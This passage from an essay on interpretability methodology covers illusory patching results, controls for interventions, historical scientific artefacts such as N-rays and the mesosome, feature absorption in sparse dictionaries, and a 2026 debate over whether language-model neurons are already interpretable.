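A researcher now copies John's value along the diagonal, halfway between the two axes, into the Mary run. John's activation measures 0.71 along this direction and Mary's −0.71, so the copy moves Mary's activation up the diagonal by 1.41. This adds 1 to both of its numbers and gives (0, 1). Because the second number is now positive, the network outputs "John". The researcher might wrongly conclude that the network reads the name from this direction. Only the first number carried the name, and it has no effect on the output. The output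 changed because the copy also raised the second number.

Makelov and colleagues found a direction like this in GPT-2, in a task where the model has to complete a sentence with the right one of two names. They used an algorithm that searches for directions that change the answer, whether or not the model normally uses the pathways involved. One warning sign was that replacing the layer's activation along this one direction had a large effect, while replacing the whole activation had little.

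Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues replied in 2024 that this definition of an illusion is too broad, because some intuitive and desirable explanations also meet it. They attributed the practical examples to how Makelov and colleagues had trained and evaluated their directions. The objection to the definition seems fair, since a direction that a network uses may also include a part that later layers ignore. But a researcher who has only seen the answer change still can't tell whether the network uses the direction or the effect is an illusion.

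A simple check is to remove the part of the direction that later layers ignore and repeat the patching. In the example, only the second number remains, and it is 0 in both runs, so copying it changes nothing. Patching a direction that the model uses should still have an effect.

This risk is lower with sparse dictionaries, because training chooses each latent's direction to reconstruct activations rather than to produce a particular answer. A researcher can still reintroduce it by trying many latents, layers and intervention strengths until one combination gives the expected answer.

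### When nothing happens

An intervention that has no effect can also mislead researchers. If a model has two routes to an answer and either is enough, blocking one may leave the answer unchanged even though the model was using it. In the Dallas example, the shortcut could hide the effect of the two-step route.

*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) treats this as a question of logic gates. An AND gate needs both of its inputs, an OR gate needs only one, and an ADDER gate adds up what each contributes. To tell them apart, researchers combine two kinds of experiment. In noising, they start with a normal run and corrupt one part. In denoising, they start with a run on a corrupted input and restore one part. For a gate with two inputs, the expected results are:

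| Gate | Corrupting one input in a normal run | Restoring one input in a corrupted run |
|---|---|---|
| AND | The output fails | The output still fails |
| OR | The output survives | The output returns |
| ADDER | The output weakens | The output partly returns |

Researchers who only corrupt parts will miss the inputs to an OR gate, and those who only restore parts will miss the inputs to an AND gate. This may help explain the complaint by Yu, Niu and colleagues (2024), in *Functional Faithfulness in the Wild*, that patching methods tend to find incomplete circuits that do not reproduce the model's behaviour.

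### What to compare an intervention with

An intervention needs a comparison, because many changes to a network will alter its answer. The usual comparison is a change of the same size in a random direction, at the same layers and tokens. This is a fairly weak test, because random directions may fall in dimensions where the network is relatively inactive, as Ameisen and colleagues note. A stricter test makes an equally large change to unrelated latents that are active on the same prompt. If suppressing latents for "fact" also stopped the model from answering "Austin", the same result from suppressing the latents for "Dallas" would be weaker evidence of their role.

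The comparison should also include any choices the researchers made, such as which layer to report. Ameisen and colleagues typically try several layers and report the one where the intervention has the largest effect, which can make a weak effect look strong. If the effects at 17 layers were independent draws from a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the largest would be about 1.8 on average. Effects at neighbouring layers are not independent, so the real bias is probably smaller. The researchers can measure it by also choosing the best layer for each comparison direction.

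Researchers who intervene on a latent should report results at several strengths, including some that the latent reaches on ordinary text. An effect that appears at normal strength and grows smoothly is more convincing than one that appears suddenly at ten times that strength.

A good intervention should also leave most of the model's other behaviour unchanged. After the swap from Texas to California, the model should still write normal sentences and answer questions unrelated to either state. Chen, Yang and colleagues warn in *Skill Path* that methods for finding circuits can pick up effects unrelated to the skill under study, because they select for preserving the model's output. An intervention should also have no effect in places where the graph gives it no role. Lindsey and colleagues confirmed this for a planned rhyme by making the change at different tokens. *Hypothesis Testing the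 Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* proposes formal tests for circuits, including whether a circuit preserves the model's behaviour and whether it contains unnecessary parts.

Finally, researchers should write down the result they expect before they run the experiment. Fixing the labels and groups in advance, as Lindsey and colleagues did, is not enough, because researchers could still explain an unexpected answer afterwards. For example, when Ameisen and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Haiku add 36 and 59 and suppressed the latents for a number ending in 6, the model confidently answered 98 instead of 95. The model seemed to have lost the 6 and added the 9 to itself, which gives a last digit of 8. By the same reasoning, suppressing the latents for a number ending in 9 should make the model add the 6 to itself and answer 92, but it answered 91.

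## Artefacts that were taken for discoveries

Scientists have sometimes believed for decades that an artefact was real, with many laboratories repeating the observation and an intervention seeming to confirm it. The reasons they believed it and the check that finally exposed the mistake varied considerably from case to case.

### Globules in every tissue

Milne-Edwards reported in 1823 that the globules in every animal tissue he examined were about the same size, 1/300 of a millimetre across. Several other observers had seen globules, and the uniform size made the globules more convincing. Many biologists were looking for the smallest unit of life, and identical spheres in every tissue seemed a good candidate.

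The uniform size of the spheres should have been a warning, because a lens with spherical aberration turns each point of the specimen into a disc whose width depends on the lens. As a rough rule, an object's apparent width is the square root of the sum of two squares, that of its true width and that of the disc's width. With a disc 3 micrometres wide, a grain of 0.5 micrometres looks 3.04 micrometres wide and a grain of 1 micrometre looks 3.16. An observer with such a lens would see spheres of nearly the same size in any finely grained tissue.

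Only four years later, in 1827, Hodgkin and Lister looked at the same kinds of tissue through a better microscope and saw fibres instead of globules. Yet Hacking notes in *Microscopes* that people were still seriously debating in the 1860s whether globules were real. The word probably helped to keep the idea alive, because it also fit blood corpuscles, fat droplets and nuclei, which are small and round even through better lenses.

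### N-rays

In 1903, eight years after the discovery of X-rays, René Blondlot, a respected physicist in Nancy, announced a new kind of radiation that he named N-rays after his city. He had been studying X-rays with a small electric spark as a detector, and the spark sometimes brightened in a way that X-rays could not explain. Later, in a dark room, he used a faintly glowing screen that seemed to brighten when N-rays reached it. Observers had to judge these small changes by eye.

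Dozens of scientists, nearly all of them French, soon reported N-rays too, coming from the sun, hardened steel and human nerves. Blondlot said he had bent the rays with an aluminium prism and measured their wavelengths. Many physicists elsewhere saw nothing, but supporters could reply that seeing the effect took practice.

The American physicist Robert Wood visited Blondlot's laboratory in September 1904 and described what happened in a letter to *Nature*. Blondlot used the prism to spread the rays into a spectrum and read out the positions where his detector brightened. Wood was surprised that a beam about 3 millimetres wide could give bright places a tenth of a millimetre apart. He then secretly removed the prism in the dark, and the readings stayed the same. In another demonstration, an observer believed that a steel file held near his eyes helped him see a dimly lit clock. Wood swapped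 the file for a piece of wood, and the observer noticed no difference.

Most physicists who still took N-rays seriously gave them up within months, about a year and a half after the first announcement. Blondlot still believed in them and declined a French journal's proposal to test them with sealed boxes.

Wood had turned the experiment into a blank by removing the prism without telling the observer. Earlier failures to see N-rays showed only that other people, with other eyes and equipment, did not see them, while Wood's test showed that Blondlot's own readings did not depend on the part that was supposed to produce them. The sociologist Malcolm Ashmore complained in 1993 that people examine Wood's story much less critically than Blondlot's. The complaint is fair because Wood worked in the dark and wrote the report himself, but many other physicists had already failed to find the rays.

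### The mesosome

The mesosome lasted much longer, and its supporters had sharp photographs. To study a bacterium in an electron microscope, biologists of the 1950s fixed it with osmium tetroxide, embedded it in resin and cut it into extremely thin slices. Nanninga (2023) recalls in *Molecular Cytology of 'Little Animals'* that Chapman and Hillier saw membranous structures inside bacteria this way in 1953 and called them peripheral bodies. In 1958 Antoinette Ryter, Edward Kellenberger and their colleagues improved the fixation so that different laboratories could get the same pictures. Philip Fitz-James found a folded membrane in the middle of *Bacillus megaterium* in 1960 and named it the mesosome.

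Biologists also proposed functions for the mesosome. Woutera van Iterson, who led the electron microscopy laboratory in Amsterdam, thought mesosomes might be the bacterial version of mitochondria. Another proposed function involved separating DNA during cell division. In 1963 François Jacob, Sydney Brenner and François Cuzin proposed that bacterial DNA is attached to the cell membrane, which grows between the two copies and moves them apart. Ryter's slices of *Bacillus subtilis* showed mesosomes touching the nucleoid, the region that contains the DNA. This led to a model in which the mesosome divides in two and each half takes one copy of the DNA. *Escherichia coli* lacked mesosomes of this kind, but its DNA could be attached directly to the membrane.

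Nanne Nanninga, who worked in van Iterson's laboratory, began studying *B. subtilis* around 1967 by freeze-fracturing. In this method, the researcher freezes living cells, breaks them open in a vacuum and makes a metal replica of the broken surface. The method needs no chemical fixative, and yeast cells frozen for it could grow again after thawing. Nanninga found no mesosomes in the unfixed cells. When he treated the cells with the fixative osmium tetroxide before freezing them, mesosomes appeared.

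This experiment was good because it changed only one step. If freeze-fracturing could not show mesosomes, the fixed cells would have lacked them too. But the experiment could not show whether the fixative had created the mesosomes or had preserved a delicate structure that freezing would otherwise have destroyed.

The absence of mesosomes after freeze-fracturing was by itself weak evidence that they were artefacts, because the technique could also fail to show structures that were there. Woldringh (2023), who worked in the same laboratory, recalls in *The Bacterial Nucleoid* that the nucleoid of *E. coli*, which holds the cell's DNA, was not always visible either, probably because of ice crystals.

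Microbiologists studying *Streptococcus faecalis* also took the results of an intervention as evidence that mesosomes were real. Mesosomes shrank when the researchers blocked DNA synthesis before fixing the cells, and grew when they blocked protein synthesis but let DNA synthesis continue. However, an artefact can also depend on the state of the specimen, so these changes did not show that mesosomes existed before the cells were fixed.

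Nanninga met disbelief at conferences, and sometimes open hostility. He ended a 1971 paper with a warning about chemically fixed material that he now says was milder than his real opinion. Woldringh remembers "emotional and unsolvable discussions" in the laboratory. As late as 1975, two microbiologists published a 59-page review titled *Mesosomes: Membranous Bacterial Organelles*.

Researchers settled whether mesosomes were artefacts mainly by studying the fixatives. In 1976 Silva and colleagues published extensive experiments on how mesosomes vary with chemical fixation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experiment in Biology* reports that various experiments showed the fixatives damage membranes directly. This damage explained how the suspected artefact arose.

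Better freezing then let microscopists avoid the fixatives. In *Electron microscopy of frozen-hydrated bacteria* (1983), Jacques Dubochet and colleagues examined slices of frozen bacteria without fixing, staining or drying them. The knife damaged the slices badly, but the damage always followed the direction of the cut, so the researchers could recognise it and allow for it. By the mid-1980s microbiologists had generally concluded that the mesosome was an artefact, about 25 years after it got its name and 15 after Nanninga first raised the possibility.

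Mesosomes are still useful as a warning and as a sign of damage. *The Stack*, which reported a new structure in an Antarctic bacterium in 2013, names them among the most common artefacts to guard against. Bacteria exposed to antibiotics often contain structures like mesosomes, and *Diaphorin, a Polyketide Produced by a Bacterial Symbiont* (2022) reports the same for *B. subtilis* exposed to the toxin diaphorin. Untreated cells had few such structures. So the picture can still contain information about the specimen, though not what microbiologists first read from it.

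### Three explanations of how microbiologists found out

The historian Nicolas Rasmussen argued in 1993 that robustness, or agreement between different techniques, failed when tested on the case of the mesosome. For about 15 years, microscopists treated images from several preparation techniques as support for the mesosome, then decided that these techniques had produced it. In his view, they did not use robustness to "decide reliably between conflicting observations". He compared the episode to the dispute over Joseph Weber's gravitational waves, because microscopists judged experiments by whether they gave the expected result. Rasmussen later extended the argument to experimental science in general, where he thinks methods keep changing and no fixed rule decides such questions.

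Culp (1994), in *Defending Robustness*, replies that a fuller reading of the research supports robustness. She cites, among others, Nanninga's freeze-fracture work, the fixation experiments of Silva and colleagues, and Dubochet's frozen slices. She argues that the evidence against the mesosome eventually came from more varied and independent methods than the evidence for it, and that microscopists were right to reject the mesosome on that basis.

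The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that nobody has a way to measure which of two conflicting bodies of evidence is more robust. Counting techniques would not be enough, because several of those that showed mesosomes relied on chemical fixation.

Hudson (1999), in *Mesosomes*, rejects robustness as an explanation. He thinks that microbiologists who relied on it would never have accepted the mesosome. Microbiologists instead asked whether the process that produced a picture was reliable. They trusted chemical fixation until experiments showed that it damaged membranes. He cites a 1981 paper by Ebersold and colleagues with "method dependent artifacts" in its title.

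Hudson later developed this view in his book *Seeing Things*, which argues that scientists should rely on their most reliable method and can ignore weaker ones. In a review for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, the philosopher Jacob Stegenga objects that this throws evidence away. If one small randomised trial found that a drug lowers the risk of death by 2%, and ten large studies of a less reliable kind found that it raises the risk by 1%, a doctor would be wrong to ignore the ten studies. Stegenga thinks the mesosome shows that robustness is useful but fallible.

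The mesosome also illustrates a practical problem with Hudson's advice. Around 1970 chemical fixation was the established method, while freeze-fracturing was new and its users still disagreed about what its pictures showed. Nanninga describes a dispute over whether a frozen membrane breaks along its surfaces or splits down the middle. The technique's inventors wrongly believed the first. A microbiologist who trusted only the method with the better record would probably have continued to believe that the mesosome was real.

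The philosopher Marcel Weber offers a simpler account, in which microbiologists used ordinary causal reasoning. They changed the fixative, saw that the mesosomes changed with it, and concluded that the fixative caused them. This account fits Nanninga's experiment best, but Nanninga still needed a second instrument to see what unfixed cells looked like.

### A neuron whose meaning changed with the text

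Interpretability has had its own artefacts. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues described one in BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. They labelled each neuron based on the examples that activated it most strongly, as researchers now do with latents, and repeated this with several collections of text, including Wikipedia, books and questions from Quora.

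The same neuron could seem to represent one clear concept with one collection and a different, equally clear concept with another. The effect also occurred for directions that mixed many neurons, so it was not limited to a few unusual neurons.

Bolukbasi and colleagues gave two reasons. Each collection contains only a narrow selection of possible sentences, and similar sentences tend to lie close together in BERT's activation space. The sentences that lie furthest in any direction are therefore often similar. Suppose a neuron responds to lists of nouns. In a collection of recipes, its strongest examples will be lists of ingredients, and a researcher might label it "food". In match reports, they will be lists of players, and the label might be "sport". The strongest examples in either collection would not reveal the mistake.

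The artefact in this case was the label given to real activations, and the researchers needed only to repeat the procedure on other text to expose it. BERT is now an old and small model, and researchers usually train recent dictionaries on broader collections of text, so the result does not measure how current tools perform. The term "interpretability illusions" has spread, however, and *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* uses it for any explanations that look valid without reflecting what the network computes.

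### Feature absorption

Sparse dictionaries can also produce a latent that has a convincing label but fails to activate on some inputs that fit the label. David Chanin and colleagues called this feature absorption in *A is for Absorption* (2024).

Suppose a network represents "starts with S" as one direction and the word "short" as another, at right angles to the first. Each has strength 1 when present. For "snake", only the S direction is present, if we ignore everything else about snakes. For "short", both are present, and this is always so, because "short" always starts with S. Two dictionaries can describe these activations, each with two latents:

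| | Separate latents | Merged latent |
|---|---|---|
| First latent points along | S | S |
| Second latent points along | "short" | halfway between S and "short" |
| Latent values for "snake" | 1 and 0 | 1 and 0 |
| Latent values for "short" | 1 and 1 | 0 and 1.41 |
| Sparsity term for "short" | 2 | 1.41 |
| Reconstruction error | 0 | 0 |

Both dictionaries rebuild every activation perfectly, but training pushes towards the merged one because its penalty is lower. As a result, the S latent does not activate on "short". Merging also helps a dictionary that keeps a fixed number of latents active, because using one latent instead of two leaves room for another.

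To produce this behaviour, the encoder only needs to set the S latent's row to the S direction minus the "short" direction. "Snake" then scores 1 and "short" scores 1 − 1, or 0, so the latent responds to words that start with S, except "short". A researcher who looks at its strongest examples will find only words that start with S, and will naturally leave the exception out of their description.

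The merged latent works only because "short" never occurs without the S direction. If it did, the merged latent would add the S direction where it did not belong, and removing it would require a negative activation of the S latent, which ReLU prevents. Absorption is therefore most likely when one concept implies another, as "spaniel" implies "dog". Absorption also needs no extra latents, unlike combinations such as "blue square", which a larger dictionary can form.

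Chanin and colleagues used first letters as a test because the right answer is obvious from the spelling. They trained probes to read the first letter of a word from a model's activations, then looked for latents that did the same. Some latents seemed to detect a letter but did not activate on certain words that began with it. The probe could still read the letter for those words, and a more specific latent, often for the word itself, contained the missing direction. The researchers checked hundreds of dictionaries and found that changing the size or the sparsity was not enough to fix this.

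Absorption could mislead a researcher reading an attribution graph. For the word "short", the graph would have no node for "starts with S", and suppressing the S latent would have no effect because it was already inactive. The researcher might conclude that the model does not use the first letter there. Lamsiyah and colleagues warn against this inference, because the information can be present even when the latent is inactive.

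#### Attempts to repair it

The best-known fix is the Matryoshka dictionary, named after the Russian nesting dolls. Training requires its first few latents to rebuild the activation on their own, then a larger group that includes them, and so on up to the full dictionary. If the smallest group contains the S latent but not the "short" latent, its squared error on "short" is 2 when the S latent is inactive and 1 when the S latent is at 1. This reduction of 1 usually outweighs the 0.59 that absorption saves in the sparsity term, depending on how heavily training weights that term. Bart Bussmann and colleagues reported in 2025 that these dictionaries had much less absorption but rebuilt activations slightly less well.

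The repair can cause a different error. In the small group, only the S latent represents the word "short", so tilting it slightly towards "short" could reduce that group's error further. The latent would then no longer point exactly along S. In 2025 Chanin and colleagues called this mixing feature hedging and found that it affects dictionaries too narrow for the features they have to describe, including the inner groups of a Matryoshka dictionary. Less absorption also doesn't guarantee that a dictionary finds the right features, since the Matryoshka design missed most of the features that Korznikov and colleagues planted.

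Other designs discourage latents from pointing in similar directions. The merged latent in the example has a cosine similarity of 0.71 to the S latent, while the separate "short" latent has a similarity of 0, so a penalty on similarity favours separate latents. Korznikov and colleagues reported in 2025 that a dictionary of this kind reduced absorption by 65%. Lamsiyah and colleagues also list designs that explicitly link general and specific latents as parent and child. These seem well suited to hierarchies like "dog" and "spaniel", but the designer must assume that the network's concepts form such a hierarchy.

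#### Latents that disappear in a paraphrase

A latent can also stop activating because other latents score higher. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studied dictionaries that keep only the k highest-scoring latents for each input. It measured how often a latent that was active on a text stayed active on a paraphrase of that text.

On GPT-2, common latents nearly always stayed active. Rare ones, active on between 0.5% and 5% of activations, stayed active 64.5% of the time when the dictionary kept 32 latents and 49.7% when it kept 128. Keeping more latents didn't help the rare ones, even though it should leave more room for them, because the additional latents have such similar scores that a small change in wording can reorder them. Active latents nearest the cutoff disappeared 94.1% of the time, compared with 0.6% for those furthest above it.

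Reconstruction improved as k grew, so a researcher who checked only reconstruction error would have chosen the less reliable setting. Huang and colleagues partly fixed the problem by training the dictionary to keep such latents above their closest competitors after rewording. This raised the figure for rare latents by 8.8 percentage points and left reconstruction about the same. Some rare latents may respond to the wording itself and should stop firing when it changes, so 100% would not be the right target.

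### What gave the artefacts away

Neither repeatability, a plausible function, nor the number of observers would have distinguished these artefacts from discoveries. Anyone who used the same fixative could reliably reproduce the mesosome, and biologists had proposed two plausible functions for it.

A more useful sign of an artefact was that the result changed with the procedure while the specimen stayed the same. Whether mesosomes appeared depended on the fixative, and the apparent meaning of BERT's neurons depended on the choice of text. N-rays showed the reverse sign, because the readings stayed the same after Wood removed a part of the apparatus that should have affected them. Both kinds of test require the researcher to change one step at a time. A researcher who compares a new dictionary on a new model with an old dictionary on an old model can't tell whether a different result comes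 from the dictionary or the model.

Better lenses also helped to separate real structures from artefacts, because they made nuclei clearer and made most of the globules disappear. This test is harder to apply to sparse dictionaries, because better reconstruction can make rare latents less reliable. Researchers would need to say in advance what kind of improvement should make a real feature clearer.

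The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that biologists could isolate nuclei and mitochondria with a centrifuge and test what they did, but never managed to isolate mesosomes. Researchers can't isolate a latent in this way, because its direction means nothing outside the network. The closest equivalent may be to show that the latent has the expected effect on the network's output when activated at normal strength.

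### The Golgi apparatus

A structure whose appearance depends on how the sample is prepared may still be real. In 1898 Camillo Golgi used a version of his silver stain on nerve cells and saw a fine network inside them, which biologists later called the Golgi apparatus. Others found it in many kinds of cell, usually after staining with silver or osmium. But it was hard to see in living cells and its shape varied between preparations, so biologists had good reason to suspect that the stain had created it, and they argued about this for half a century.

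In 1949 George Palade and Albert Claude concluded that the Golgi apparatus was an artefact. They had found that fatty droplets in cells could turn into similar-looking layered shapes during preparation. Much the same kind of evidence, a suspicious image and a known process that could produce it, later counted against the mesosome.

Those who dismissed the Golgi apparatus as an artefact were wrong. In 1954, electron micrographs by Albert Dalton and Marie Felix showed a stack of flattened membrane sacs where the stain had shown the apparatus. These cells had also been fixed with osmium, so the micrographs alone could not rule out every kind of artefact. But biologists later separated the sacs from other parts of the cell and found characteristic enzymes in them. In the 1960s, Palade and his colleagues gave pancreas cells radioactive amino acids and tracked the new proteins through the Golgi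 apparatus on their way out of the cell.

Palade and Claude had shown that specimen preparation could produce something like the Golgi apparatus, but not that it had produced the one Golgi saw. Nanninga's comparison left a similar question open until other researchers found out what the fixative did to membranes and examined bacteria without it.

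## Whether neurons with several meanings were a misreading

Researchers began to train sparse dictionaries because single neurons often seemed to respond to unrelated things. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata, who works at the AI startup Goodfire, questioned this reason in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay that he calls a working hypothesis. He argued that weak tools and faults in older networks had made most of these neurons look incoherent. If he is right, the field built a new instrument partly to correct the faults of an old one. Cammarata had helped to persuade the field of the earlier view when he co-wrote *Zoom In*.

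### Cats, cars and dogs

The most famous polysemantic neuron, in one of the later layers of InceptionV1, responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Olah and colleagues considered whether these had some feature in common and decided they did not. When they generated images to activate the neuron strongly, they saw whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts. AISafety.info's *what are polysemantic neurons* gives newcomers the same explanation, that the neuron "just happened to get two unrelated features attached to it".

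Another example in *Zoom In* suggested that networks give neurons several meanings for a reason, rather than by accident. One layer of InceptionV1 has a clear car detector, built from window and wheel detectors. In the next layer, the car signal spreads over a group of neurons that mostly seemed to detect dogs. Olah and colleagues thought the network was saving space. Dogs and cars seldom appear in the same photograph, so a later layer could recover the car from the pattern across the dog neurons. They called this superposition. Cammarata, who found the circuit with Olah in 2019, says it was the only such circuit they showed and the only one he ever saw.

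Superposition would make neurons a poor unit of study. If a network stores unrelated features together just because they don't interfere, many other combinations would have worked about as well. A researcher would then learn almost nothing from which features share a neuron, and would have to separate the features before studying them, which is what sparse dictionaries are designed to do.

Early work on language models was just as discouraging. In 2023 Bricken and colleagues scored the neurons of their one-layer model from 0 to 14. The median neuron got 0, meaning the rater could form no hypothesis about it. That year, a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI used GPT-4 to explain the neurons of GPT-2. By the project's most generous measure, about 1.7% of those neurons were interpretable.

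### The case for a misreading

Cammarata now thinks that the cat-and-car neuron detects a sharp V that opens outwards. DeepTech's *AI黑箱要被AI破解了* (2026) reports that he came to this view after going back to the images that activate the neuron and to its connections with other neurons. Fox faces, some rising flames and some jets of water also activate it, and rounded shapes suppress it.

The whiskers in the older pictures may have come from the way researchers made the pictures. An algorithm changed an image step by step to raise the neuron's activation, and it could add anything that helped. According to *推翻一切！* (2026), from the Chinese technology site Leiphone, the training photographs included many cats and dogs, so the algorithm tended to add whiskers and fur. Cammarata's team adjusted the algorithm to stay closer to the activations that real photographs produce.

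Leiphone gives a similar explanation for the dog neurons. They detect whether an object faces the camera and has two matching sides, which can be true of a dog or a car. Cammarata adds that nothing in the later layers reads the combination of neurons that was supposed to hide the car.

Almost any two things have something in common, and a researcher who looks for it will usually find it. The V shape is a better explanation than one fitted only to cats and cars, because it also covers foxes and flames. A stronger test would measure the neuron's response to drawn V shapes at many angles, as Olah's group did with curves, and to cat faces and car fronts with the V removed. The claim about the hidden car is harder to check because it rests on a negative result. A later layer might use the combination only for unusual images, or a second route through the network might hide the effect of cutting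 the first.

Cammarata's other explanation concerns the network itself. When he and his colleagues first studied the last layer of InceptionV1, they found almost no interpretable neurons. He has since trained networks of the same size on the same data, with ordinary modern improvements, and reports that 99 to 100% of their last-layer neurons are easy to interpret. DeepTech identifies the newer design as ConvNeXt, in which each layer adds to the result of the layer before instead of replacing it.

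This is probably his best evidence about vision networks, but it doesn't show that the early researchers misread InceptionV1's last layer. The neurons there were hard to interpret, and he says retraining the original design still produces messy deep layers. On his account, the mistake was to generalise from one badly designed network. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* fits this account. It found that neurons were a worse basis for explaining AlexNet, an even older image classifier, than the directions in which its activations vary most.

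To test what happens when a network runs out of neurons, Cammarata also reduced one layer of InceptionV1 from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the network. The ten neurons became broader, not the jumbles of unrelated things that superposition seems to predict. For example, the original layer had separate neurons for curves at different angles, while the small one had a neuron for curves and rings in general.

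This result is weaker than it looks. Superposition suits rare features, but curves appear in nearly every photograph, so the hypothesis gives little reason to expect neurons with several meanings in an early layer. Compressing a later layer, where a neuron may respond to one breed of dog, would be a fairer test.

Instead of superposition, Cammarata proposes what he calls recursive generalisation, in which each new meaning of a neuron grows out of an earlier one. In one language model, a neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last meanings would think they were unrelated. Researchers can test this explanation by saving copies of the network during training and checking whether the intermediate meanings appeared between the first and last.

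### What the neurons of language models respond to

The neurons in many current language models are slightly different from InceptionV1's. Each one takes two readings of the residual stream, called the gate and the up value, and its activation is

activation = SiLU(gate) × up

where SiLU leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns large negative ones into nearly zero. With a gate of 3 and an up value of 2, the activation is about 5.7. If the up value is −2, it is about −5.7. A neuron can therefore be strongly active in either direction, and Cammarata calls the two directions its poles.

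In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7% have two related jobs, and he does not yet understand 2 to 4%. He reports similar results for much larger models.

DeepTech describes a test of the explanations on 200 random neurons. AI agents used each explanation to write new texts that should activate the neuron and texts with a similar meaning that should not. Where the researchers could properly evaluate the explanation, 76% of the texts that should activate the neuron did so strongly, as did 11% of those that should not.

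A test like this can show that an explanation is accurate, but an explanation that misses one of a neuron's two meanings could still pass. Suppose a neuron responds to cats and cars, and an agent describes it as a cat neuron. New texts about cats will activate it and texts about dogs will not, so the description gets a perfect score without mentioning cars. To find the second meaning, researchers have to start from the texts that activate the neuron and check whether the description covers them.

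Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) did this in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a technical paper that followed Cammarata's essay and that Cammarata co-wrote. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer of such a model has many separate groups of neurons, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them.

They first tested how many activations matter by setting the weakest 92.2% of the experts' activations to zero on every token. The model's loss, which measures how far off its predictions are, rose by 2.9%. If the loss started at 2, it rose by 0.058, which is about the same as giving the correct next token 6% less probability each time. Most of a neuron's influence came from activations in the top 3% or bottom 3% of its range.

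Next they traced what drives each neuron and which later parts of the model use its output, and grouped similar cases into modes. Most neurons had either a single mode or one mode that accounted for nearly all the effect. To test whether neurons are special, this part of the study includes random directions, which are arbitrary mixtures of neurons, as a control. If random directions also had only a few modes each, the small number would come from the grouping method. Korznikov and colleagues' frozen dictionaries scored surprisingly well with random directions, which is a good reason to make this comparison.

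Finally, AI agents wrote a description of each neuron, and another model used it to predict the neuron's behaviour:

- It judged whether a passage would activate the neuron, with 95% accuracy when the alternative was random text.
- It simulated the neuron's strong activations token by token. Putting the simulated values into the model repaired 73% of the repairable damage from switching the neuron off.
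- It wrote texts that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

The judge's 95% accuracy limits how many second meanings the descriptions can have missed. If half of the test passages activated the neuron, the judge missed at most one in ten of those. But random text is easy to tell apart from passages that activate the neuron. Suppose a neuron is active in one passage out of 100, and the judge is right 95% of the time on both active and inactive passages. In every 100 passages, it will correctly flag 0.95 on average and wrongly flag 4.95, so only about 16% of the passages it flags will activate the neuron. The simulation result seems more convincing, because the simulated values have to work inside the model.

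### Looking at what a neuron writes

Shone and Dunlap (2026) reached a similar conclusion by a different approach in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, work done in a fellowship programme at Anthropic. They looked at what each neuron contributes to the model's output as well as what activates it. Each neuron always adds the same list of numbers to the residual stream, multiplied by its activation, and they used a method called the J-lens to translate this contribution into words.

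One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active for both the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. It contributes the word "John" in both cases, although by the usual standard it has two unrelated meanings. An earlier automatic description of when the neuron is active did not mention John.

Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, though their method can detect only concepts that it can describe in words. Looking for such cases is a good test of superposition. If a neuron helped to store both cars and dogs, its fixed contribution would contain some of each, so a car would produce a trace of dog in that neuron's output, which other neurons would cancel.

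They also found that a neuron's contribution would keep roughly the same meaning in most other layers. Facts were more spread out. Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but those neurons generally represented things related to the fact.

In a companion study, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) selected neurons for practical tasks. These neurons usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples, but they changed a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods did.

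Some support predates the essay. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that a language model's neurons give as sparse a description as the latents of sparse autoencoders, and they used neurons to trace circuits. This removes one practical argument for dictionaries, which was that circuit diagrams made of neurons would be too large. It also fits Shabalin and Piotrowski's finding that many transcoder latents closely match single neurons.

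Leiphone goes further and suggests that dictionaries may have created the separated features rather than detected them, because Cammarata found that the dictionaries' latents responded to a broader range of things than the original neurons did. That doesn't follow, because a broad latent may be a poor description of something real. Even a flawed dictionary wouldn't show that the network has no features to separate.

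### More neurons for every token

Tigges and colleagues' results on weak activations come from a single model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a reply by a group writing under a pseudonym, extended the measurement to 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. The group allowed the same 2.9% rise in loss and measured how many neurons each model had to keep on every token.

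Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so the number it needed rose about twentyfold. The number also rose in the other three families that do not use experts:

| Family | Sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
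| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

The figure for the model that Goodfire tested also depends on which neurons one counts. Tigges and colleagues left intact the shared expert, which processes every token. When inneratom-ai counted that expert too, the share of active neurons the model kept rose from 7.8% to about 18%. Ranking all the neurons together lowered the necessary share to 12%.

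The group also found a possible artefact. Neurons inside experts look unusually selective, but each expert processes only the tokens that the router sends to it. A neuron that receives little except punctuation will look like a punctuation neuron. In two mixture-of-experts models, the group sorted the same tokens with a standard clustering method instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. Much of the apparent selectivity in those models therefore came from the sorting. The group has not yet tried this on the model that Goodfire tested, where the router depends much less on what the token is.

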